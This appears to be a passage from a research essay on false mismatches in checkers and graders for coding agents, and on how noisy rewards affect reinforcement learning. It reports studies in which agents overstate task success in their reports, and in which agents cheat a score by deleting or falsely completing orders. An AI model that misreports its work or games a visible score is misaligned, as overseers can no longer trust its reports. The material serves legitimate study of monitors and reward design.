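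The first experiment tested whether graders reject good patches when they have no network access. The researchers took 312 patches that SWE-bench Pro's official grader had accepted. They ran each patch's tests three times with the downloads it needed, three times offline, and three times offline with the patch's own packages supplied. 281 patches gave usable results, and none failed offline. This did not support the hypothesis, set before data collection, that at least 3% would be lost.

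The result is weaker than the number 281 suggests. Only 59 of the patches, all in the programming language Go, faced different conditions, because only their tests might need to download packages. For the other 222, the three setups were identical. If the true rejection rate is $p$ and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no rejection among 59 is $(1-p)^{59}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper confidence limit

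$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 4.95\%$$

so a rate of 3% is still possible. The 59 patches came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task are unlikely to be fully independent. Counting tasks instead, the upper limit on the share with a rejection is 11.3%. The researchers also excluded one Go task because its reference solution failed every time without a network. Other correct solutions to that task would probably fail too.

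An extension to 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive. Two of 146 patches failed one of their three offline runs, but the reference solution for one of the tasks crashed in the same way even with all its packages available, so the network restriction may not have caused these failures.

The researchers did find false rejections when they looked for them. Some offline graders use a cache that holds only the packages the reference solution needs. The researchers reconstructed such a cache for 11 Go tasks whose reference solution changes the project's packages, basing it on *LEGO-RL*'s tools. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 patches that the official grader had accepted failed all three runs with the cache. On one task, patches from three different models failed because they used a different version of a small library than the reference solution did. All six patches passed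 once the researchers supplied the missing packages. This shows that the error can happen, but six out of 15 is not an estimate of its frequency, because the researchers chose tasks where they expected it. The same kind of cache caused no losses on five other tasks.

The second experiment used the records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent modifies itself and keeps versions that score well. The researchers repeated 1,929 of its recorded evaluations, running each three times on four processors and three times on a quarter of a processor. Only two evaluations gave varying results on four processors. Cutting processor time changed the majority verdict in those two evaluations and no others.

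In another 23 evaluations (1.2%), all six reruns contradicted the recorded verdict.

| Evaluations | Project | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Astropy | Someone had since removed a faulty entry from the list of required tests |
| 9 | Sphinx | Required tests fetch a web page, but the reruns had no network |
| 7 | Django | No cause identified, and the disagreement did not recur on a second machine |

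The Django patches passed all 42 runs on the first machine and failed all 42 on the second, where the logs contained the same database errors as the original records. Someone who repeated these tests on only one machine would have seen the same result every time and trusted it.

The 23 disagreements went in both directions. If each agent had accurately reported its recorded result, reruns on the first machine would have contradicted nine reports of success and 14 reports of failure.

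The researchers also repeated the evaluations with rebuilt images. The majority verdict changed in 16 of the 1,929 evaluations (0.83%). Eight of these were Astropy evaluations that failed every time with the old images and passed every time with the new ones. The old and new images had different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but the researchers did not establish whether this was the reason.

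None of these changes altered which version of the agent scored best. The best version had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so reversing their order would have taken at least 13 changed verdicts. Such a margin gives little protection in training, where a single wrong verdict changes the reward for an attempt. The experiment also kept the system's history fixed, so it could not show how wrong verdicts might have affected later versions.

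### Errors that repeat

A race may occur at random. The service might take one second to load or three, depending on how busy the machine is, which the agent cannot predict. A package cache or network rule, by contrast, affects the same kind of solution every time.

The average error rate can hide this difference. If a race makes 1% of checks fail at random, α is 1% for every solution. If instead 1% of solutions add a package that is missing from the cache, and the checker rejects all of them, the average α is still 1%, but it is 100% for those solutions and zero for the rest. An agent can learn to avoid adding packages, but it can't prevent random failures.

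Repeating the check a few times often reveals a random error but not a systematic one. The six patches that failed with the reference solution's cache failed every time, and most of the disagreements with the Darwin Gödel Machine's records also recurred every time on the first machine.

Some races are systematic too. In the timeline above, the trainer always closes the sandbox before the checker queries the service, so every agent that restarts the service and accurately reports that it is healthy will get a mismatch. An agent that doesn't mention the service's health will not.

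## When a claim is matched to the wrong evidence

The date-parser report ends by claiming that no configuration file changed. To run the tests, the agent had installed the project's dependencies, and the package manager rewrote the lock file, a generated list of every package's exact version. The checker compares the repository with a copy from the start of the task, finds that the lock file differs and returns a mismatch. The tests are sound and the environment is stable, so repeating the check would give the same verdict.

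Whether this mismatch is false depends on what the sentence means. Most developers would take it to mean that the agent left the project's settings alone. On that reading, the claim is accurate, and the right evidence is the content of the settings files. If "configuration file" covers every file that affects the build, the claim is inaccurate. The checker's designer has to decide on a reading before choosing the evidence, and comparing all files means using the broadest reading.

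### Wrong scope, object or moment

An agent that changes one module may run only that module's tests and write that all tests passed. The claim is accurate if the rest of the report makes clear which tests the agent means. A checker that runs the whole repository's test suite, or a hidden one, is testing a broader claim than the agent made.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes a case of this. Dhuri gave four coding agents a series of small programming tasks with hidden tests, and in one condition added a 278-word file of rules. Under these rules, agents had to implement exactly what the task asked, but also require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request, wherever a client might retry. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, required the key on routes where the task didn't mention one. Its own tests passed, but the hidden tests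 never send a key, and its score on them fell from 99% without the file to 68% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed when fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

Dhuri calls these 11 reports "over-claims", but notes that the label does not mean the agent's statement about its own tests was false. A checker that compared that statement with the hidden tests would have returned 11 false mismatches. The claim that the task was complete is harder to judge, because the hidden tests follow Dhuri's own reading of two conflicting rules. All 11 steps come from four repositories, where later steps inherited the first step's change, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

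A checker can also apply a rule to code the rule doesn't cover. Dhuri's automatic code checkers flagged 31 possible defects, and he judged all 31 to be false alarms when he reviewed them without knowing which condition they came from. Fourteen came from a check for exact comparisons, which flagged code that compared payment identifiers, although the rules file forbids such comparisons only for amounts of money. If an agent had accurately reported that its code followed this rule, a checker relying on these flags would have marked the report false.

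*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines ten claimed fixes from a multi-agent production system. Four failed a check that looked for the named code and its callers, and two of those failures involved a misidentified location. Ten claims are too few to give a useful failure rate. A report can be right that a bug is gone but name the wrong function, and a single verdict on the whole sentence can't record both.

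Evidence can also come from the wrong version of the thing being checked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was for an older version of the code, and the new build had not started. A checker can make the reverse mistake if it reads an old crash record after the agent has deployed a working version.

Even with a complete log, a checker can match a claim to evidence from the wrong time. Suppose the agent ran the date parser's tests before its edit to reproduce the bug, and three failed. After the edit, all 212 passed. A checker that searches the log for failures may find the earlier run and contradict the report. The same mistake can also hide a false claim. One agent that Yang and colleagues studied reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had only some supporting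 code. A later edit corrected the button, so a check of the final code would probably have confirmed the original claim.

### Side effects and missing records

The lock file changed as a normal side effect of installing packages. Running tests can also leave caches, compiled files and logs. A checker that attributes every changed file to the agent's editing will mark accurate claims as false after ordinary commands. This error is systematic, because an agent can avoid it by not mentioning configuration files.

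A checker can also make the opposite mistake and reject a claim about a normal side effect. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a language-model system that compares agents' reports with the record of their work. In one report, an agent claimed that `npm install`, the usual command for installing JavaScript packages, had generated a lock file. The record showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command then succeeded in the same directory. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file existed.

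Missing records cause worse trouble when a checker treats them as proof that nothing happened. In another part of Dhuri's study, agents worked with a mock service behind a filter that blocked forbidden requests before they could reach the service and appear in its log. The scoring code read that log and ignored the filter's blocks, so Dhuri had to count them separately. He found 11, from 5 of 90 runs. If an agent had accurately admitted trying a forbidden route, a checker with only the service's log would have found no such request and penalized the admission.

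Agents sometimes treat missing records as proof too. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study filtered a code-checking tool's output down to one line, which showed how many files the tool had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but later validation found a formatting error. The filtered line could not show whether the files were clean, so a checker with no other evidence should not have confirmed or contradicted the claim.

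### Tests stricter than the claim

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task to fix a crash in Django, a web framework. A form field for choosing dates crashes when a request contains a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task description never mentions. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. An agent that made this fix could accurately report that large years no longer crash the field, but a checker that relies on the test would contradict the report.

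Such tests are common because benchmarks take them from real projects, where developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review labeled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In another, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

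The broken tasks had four main kinds of fault.

| Fault | Likely effect on a checker |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details that the task does not specify | Rejects correct work |
| The task omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce | Rejects correct work |
| The task description points to the wrong behavior | Rejects work that follows the description |
| Tests cover too little of the requested feature | Accepts incomplete work |

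The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, where the task asks for one space and the hidden test expects two. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so the 30% includes tasks with problems other than overly strict tests.

The share of broken tasks isn't a false mismatch rate α either, because models can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder, some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes another auditor, who estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks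 were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests, some of which required exact class names.

Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests. They used two language models to judge whether every reasonable fix would pass, and flagged a task when both answers were no. This flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had already screened. On tasks where the right answer was known, the two models together flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. One of the models alone flagged 18% of the sound ones.

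An earlier audit supports the figure for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. Aggarwal and Hu cite its finding that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any tasks with faulty tests that o3 consistently solved.

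Aggarwal and Hu checked their flags by having a language model loosen the questionable requirements. They then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix, and 61% passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, since a looser test also accepts more bad work. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. In most of the cases they inspected from this comparison, the patch fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that the original tests had wrongly rejected.

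### Errors in real work reports

The reports that checkers assess often contain errors. Yang and colleagues studied these errors in SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They looked for exchanges in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, and found 395 such claims in 297 cases. For 56 of them (14%), the records did not show the state of the work, so the researchers could not determine what was wrong. They sorted the other 339 into four categories with 11 subtypes.

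| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Incomplete work; unhandled conditions; intermediate results presented as proof | An agent pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities; wrong actions; wrong check results | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
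| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes; incorrect technical rules | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong state | An agent said its fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category. Two authors classified the claims independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so subtler errors are probably underrepresented.

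Many of the overstated claims came with evidence for something narrower. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried the plugin in the real program, it hung. A checker that matched this claim to the passing test would have marked the claim as confirmed, so poor matching can lower δ too.

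To measure how often reports contain errors, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, took at most one report from each, and excluded unsuitable ones, which left 435 reports. One author labeled the claims using the conversation and tool records from before the report, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what they established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of those had three or more. Unresolved claims did not count as unfaithful.

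### FaithDetector's error rates

FaithDetector runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with instructions that draw on the four categories. It receives the report and the earlier record of the work, but none of the user's later complaints. It picks out the claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with its evidence and reasons. Yang and colleagues compared it with a baseline that used the same model and let it search the same records, but only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

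| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims that it cleared | 97.76% | 95.83% |

The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports. Going by the percentages, FaithDetector wrongly flagged 42 of 1,872 faithful claims and missed 63 of 484 unfaithful ones. If faithful claims stand in for accurate ones, α is 2.24%, δ is 86.98%, and the informativeness J is about 0.85, compared with about 0.56 for the baseline.

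The 91% precision depends on the share of claims that are unfaithful, which was about 21% in this test. If training reduced that share to 2% without changing α or δ, only 44% of the flagged claims would be unfaithful, and most penalties would fall on faithful claims.

All these rates depend on the annotators' rules. If the rules had required agents to confirm every side effect, the alarm about the `npm install` lock file would have been correct. The annotators also labeled some claims unfaithful because they lacked support, though such claims can still be true. When FaithDetector flags an unsupported claim that is true, the study counts a correct detection, but penalizing the claim would be a false mismatch. If α counted these cases as errors, it could be higher than 2.24%. The study also excludes unresolved claims from the error rates, but a checker used in training will encounter them and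 needs a rule for them.

Even a low α adds up over a whole report, as it did for the four claims about the date parser. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a fully accurate report with $n$ claims is $1 - 0.9776^n$, or about 13% for six claims, close to the average in the test, and 36% for 20. At the baseline's error rate, these chances would be 23% and 57%. They are lower if false alarms cluster as flaky tests do, for example because a missing log affects several claims at once, but the average number of false alarms per report is still 0.13 for six claims and 0.45 for 20. If each false alarm carries a penalty of λ, an agent can reduce its average penalty by making fewer claims.

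### Judges that mistake failure for cheating

A language-model judge can connect a claim to evidence without a hand-written rule for each kind of claim, but it may treat an honest failure as misconduct. Advani, whose judges were poor at recognizing false success, also compared their scores for failed runs in which the agent claimed success and failed runs in which it admitted failure. Since neither kind of run had completed the task, a good judge of completion would have scored them about equally. However they were prompted, all the judges rated the runs with admitted failures as more likely to have failed. A penalty based on such scores would be higher for the agents that admitted failure.

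*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether judges could tell cheating from honest failure. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without the required evidence. Kezendirane labeled every run by replaying it, not by relying on a judge's opinion. The main set contained 14 runs with cheating attempts and 35 honest failures, all by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

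The judges received the complete log and a summary of how each action had changed the state. One prompt defined cheating as the two known actions, while a broader prompt included any action that raised the score without real progress.

| Judge | Prompt | Cheating runs flagged | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two known actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broader | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
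| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two known actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Broader | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Program with two fixed rules | None | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

For the small judge, the prompt that produced fewer false alarms also missed more cheating. Gemini, the stronger model, kept false alarms low with both prompts, and with the broader prompt it balanced the two kinds of error better than any other language model. Giving the small judge more evidence did not help much. With the narrower prompt, adding the summary of state changes raised the number of cheating runs it caught from 10 to 13, but also raised the number of honest failures it flagged from 10 to 20 out of 35.

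In a larger set of runs by another small model, the same judge and prompt flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes. Nearly all of those failures had visible scores below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores can't explain the flags. The small judge seems to have often flagged ordinary work, whether or not the task succeeded.

Gemini was much worse at detecting a form of cheating that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent added easy extra orders to raise the share marked complete. Kezendirane tested this with 25 scripted runs, and Gemini flagged none of them, although it often described the extra work correctly. The small judge, given only the log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs. But all of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders. An agent or trainer using those explanations to correct the behavior would look for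 the wrong action.

These results come from one artificial task and only 14 cheating runs in the main comparison. The two judges also differ in more than ability, so the experiment can't show that a stronger model will always raise fewer false alarms. In the set with the 25 honest runs, Gemini flagged seven (28%) when given the broader prompt and only the log, far more than the 3% in the table.

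## What wrong verdicts do to reinforcement learning

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of accurate claims (α = 0.05) and catches 90% of inaccurate ones (δ = 0.9). An agent makes 10,000 claims, 70% of them accurate. The checker penalizes 2,700 inaccurate claims and 350 accurate ones, so about one penalty in nine is a mistake. If training makes more of the agent's claims accurate, the checker has fewer inaccurate claims to catch but still rejects 5% of the accurate ones, so a larger share of its penalties are mistakes.

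If a share $s$ of the claims is accurate, the share of mismatch verdicts that fall on accurate claims is

$$\frac{\alpha s}{\alpha s + \delta(1-s)}$$

| Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims penalized, per 10,000 claims | Accurate claims penalized, per 10,000 claims | Share of penalties on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,700 | 350 | 11% |
| 95% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 99% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

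With these error rates, mistaken penalties outnumber deserved ones once about 94.7% of claims are accurate. The total number of penalties falls from 3,050 to 585 as the agent improves, but it can't fall below 500. A developer who sees the mismatch rate settle near 6% might conclude that the agent still misreports that often, when it actually misreports 1% of the time.

Real graders can be worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders used for reinforcement learning. It cites an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics grader had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the reference answer only in language, formatting or notation.

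The penalty still favors accurate claims. In the last row of the table, an accurate claim has a 5% chance of a penalty and an inaccurate one a 90% chance. In every row, getting a claim right instead of wrong raises the average reward by λ(δ − α). But as the agent improves, a growing share of its penalties fall on accurate claims.

### Expected reward when errors are random

Cai and colleagues treat the grader as a noisy channel. An answer has a true reward $R^*$, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the grader returns an observed reward $\tilde{R}$, which may differ. They write $\rho_1$ for the probability that a correct answer gets 0, and $\rho_0$ for the probability that an incorrect answer gets 1. For claims in a report, $\rho_1 = \alpha$ and $\rho_0 = 1 - \delta$. The average observed reward is then a linear function of the true one:

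$$E[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)R^* + \rho_0 = J R^* + (1 - \delta)$$

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, an inaccurate claim earns 0.10 on average and an accurate one earns 0.95. The gap is 0.85, which is J. A perfect checker would give a gap of 1, so the checker's errors shrink the gap, but accurate claims still earn more. The constant 1 − δ has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes it.

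This result assumes that error rates are the same for every task and output, and that, once the correctness of an answer is fixed, errors don't depend on anything else the model wrote. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a real grader's errors can depend on the content of an answer, which violates the first assumption and can partly violate the second. Errors caused by a server that sometimes starts too slowly for a test come fairly close to meeting both. Errors from the checker that mistakes a rewritten lock file for a changed configuration file do not, because it only penalizes reports that mention configuration files.

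### One false mismatch in a group of eight

The average doesn't show what happens in a single update. Suppose eight attempts at the date bug all do the work correctly and end in accurate reports. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no mismatch and 0 if it finds one. With a perfect checker, all eight rewards are 1, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change.

Now the checker wrongly rejects one report. The mean reward is 0.875 and the population standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.331. The rejected report gets an advantage of

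$$\frac{0 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx -2.65$$

and the other seven get +0.38 each. This update consists entirely of error, since the eight reports were equally accurate. At α = 0.05, with independent errors, 34% of groups like this one contain at least one false mismatch. Larger groups make each one more severe. A single rejected report in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about −7.9 for a group of 64.

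If the checker rejects all eight reports, perhaps because a network outage breaks every test run, all the rewards are 0, so the advantages are again 0. The eight attempts are wasted, but the model learns nothing wrong from them.

Random errors affect a different report each time, so their effects on wording mostly cancel over many groups, although they make individual updates less reliable. If the checker rejects the same kind of statement every time, the effects on wording accumulate.

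### When accuracy rises, stalls or falls

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where GRPO leads after many updates if errors are random. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives an incorrect answer, or here an inaccurate report. On average, over large groups, the advantage of an accurate report exceeds that of an inaccurate one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct output and one kind of incorrect output, gives

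$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ is there because GRPO needs both accurate and inaccurate reports to compare. The other is there because the same change in the model's parameters moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. If the model never produces an accurate report, GRPO has nothing to reinforce and $p$ stays at 1.

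The sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, $p$ falls toward zero.

At J = 0, $p$ only drifts at random. A checker that reruns a flaky suite has a J near zero for claims about flaky failures. A flaky failure in the agent's own run makes one in the rerun neither more nor less likely, so the checker contradicts true and false claims about such failures equally often.

When J is negative, training makes the model less accurate. For example, an agent may restart a service and accurately report that it is healthy. If the checker always queries the service after the trainer has closed the sandbox, it rejects that report and would accept a false report that the service is down. J is −1 for these claims.

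Rad and colleagues conclude that with J above zero, random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equation implies a longer delay for an agent that is already accurate. Dividing the speed of learning under a noisy checker by the speed under a perfect one gives

$$J\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, as before, the results are as follows.

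| Accurate reports | Speed of learning compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|
| 70% | 85% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 36% |

J is 0.85 in every row, so the slowdown comes from σ. With a perfect checker, the rewards in a group become nearly identical as the agent improves, σ shrinks, and GRPO magnifies the rare penalty for an inaccurate report. False mismatches keep σ above about 0.22, which limits this magnification.

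The difference grows over time. If the checker never rejects an accurate report, $p$ eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², even if some inaccurate reports get through. If α is above zero, $p$ shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so reducing it to a tenth of its value takes ten times as many updates in total, instead of about three times as many.

Wrong verdicts can also change the final result. Trainers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior. With this penalty, $p$ settles between zero and its original value, at a level that depends on J, so more training does not make up for the checker's errors.

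To test the role of J, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and reversed the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%. Here, α is the share of correct programs the grader rejects, and δ is the share of incorrect programs it rejects.

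| α | δ | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction in every row, but training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached 20.8%.

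The two settings with J = 0.3 suggest that wrongly accepting incorrect programs does more harm than wrongly rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues draw this conclusion and cite the result as support for their 1/t and 1/t² rates. But those rates predict the opposite and apply only when a model is close to perfect.

A better explanation comes from J/σ, which depends on how accurate the model already is. If the model solves 12.8% of problems, J/σ is about 1.6 for the grader that rejects too much and 0.7 for the one that accepts too much. If it solves 95%, the values are 0.7 and 2.5. So for an agent whose reports are already mostly accurate, false mismatches should slow learning more than missed errors at the same J. The experiments here did not test this prediction, which applies only to random errors.

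### How the grouping of errors matters

In the example with eight reports, one false mismatch misled the model but eight did not. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested a broader version of this effect in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. They switched 10% of the test results between pass and fail, and varied which results were switched together.

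| Results reversed together | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every attempt in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test of one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected the whole group lowered performance by at most about one and a half points, while those that affected individual attempts lowered it by three to five. Most of these figures come from only one or two training runs, but both models show the same pattern.

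The likely reason is mathematical. Reversing every result in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1 - 2q)$ times the correct one, or 80% of it when $q$ is 10%. Good attempts still rank above bad ones most of the time. Reversing the results of individual attempts changes their order within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation can then enlarge the error.

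For false mismatches alone, errors that affect the whole group do even less harm, because they make the rewards equal and the group then has no effect on the model. An outage that hits all 64 attempts at a task therefore does less harm than one that hits half of them, although it produces twice as many false mismatches.

Plesner and colleagues also increased the share of groups with reversed results. Qwen3 8B scored within one point of its error-free training result when up to 20% of groups were reversed, about two points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

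In another experiment, language models acted as judges, predicting whether each test would pass instead of running it. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of true passes, so α was below 10%, but the smaller judge had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the results it accepted were failures. A low α is therefore not enough for training to succeed. These are single runs, and each judge graded a different model's programs, so they don't isolate the cause of the difference.

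*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes mathematically how reward can rise while correctness falls because a grader accepts wrong answers. It also shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these mistakes by the grader. A trainer therefore can't treat a rising reward as evidence that the grader is good enough.

### Why published tolerances differ

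Results from other experiments with random errors range from almost no loss to complete failure. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, and left out clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the model. Restoring clipping raised the score under noisy rewards by about six points, so part of the loss may have come from the training setup.

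Some results seem to contradict the theory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, for which J is zero, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. The gains from random rewards were small or absent in models from other families, and they largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. The model may have improved because it had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of MATH-500. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising score on this benchmark is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything.

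Most of the evidence comes from similar models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Errors that repeat

The random errors in these experiments change from one attempt to the next, but a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time. The grader rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts one particular wrong answer. For that question, α is 1 and δ is below 1, so J is negative, even if the grader's average J is high.

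Earlier research had reported that a model could learn well from a dataset in which every reference answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked that dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

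The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so the grader was rewarding errors that the model already tended to make. As a result, the model's average training reward was 149% higher than with correct references.

Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Cai and colleagues' method for correcting rewards with known error rates did not reliably recover the lost points, because it assumes that errors are random.

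The two papers disagree less than the words "good enough" and "destructive" in their titles suggest. At 10% noise, both report small losses from errors shared by a whole group. The large losses in Zhu and Kang's paper occur when at least half of the reference answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the kind of error. Random reversals still leave some useful signal, while wrong references based on the model's own mistakes consistently reward the wrong behavior.

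### What systematic rejection teaches

Wrong reference answers make the grader both reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separated these two errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer, and added specific faults to the grader.

Random errors leave α and δ constant during training. Systematic errors can change both, because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

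One fault was rejecting correct answers that contained the LaTeX code for starting a displayed formula, and another was rejecting correct answers without it. After training, the researchers measured each model's share of correct answers on 500 new problems.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
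| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that wrongly rejecting correct answers delays training but leads to similar final performance. Qwen's results fit this conclusion well, but OLMo lost nearly nine points under one of the formula rules and 13.5 when the grader rejected half of its correct answers at random. The experiment does not show whether longer training would have closed these gaps.

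The rule against the formula code lowered OLMo's accuracy by only half a point, because the model could stop using the code and earn full reward again. It had no way to avoid random rejection. A systematic error can therefore do little harm to accuracy because the model changes its behavior to get around it.

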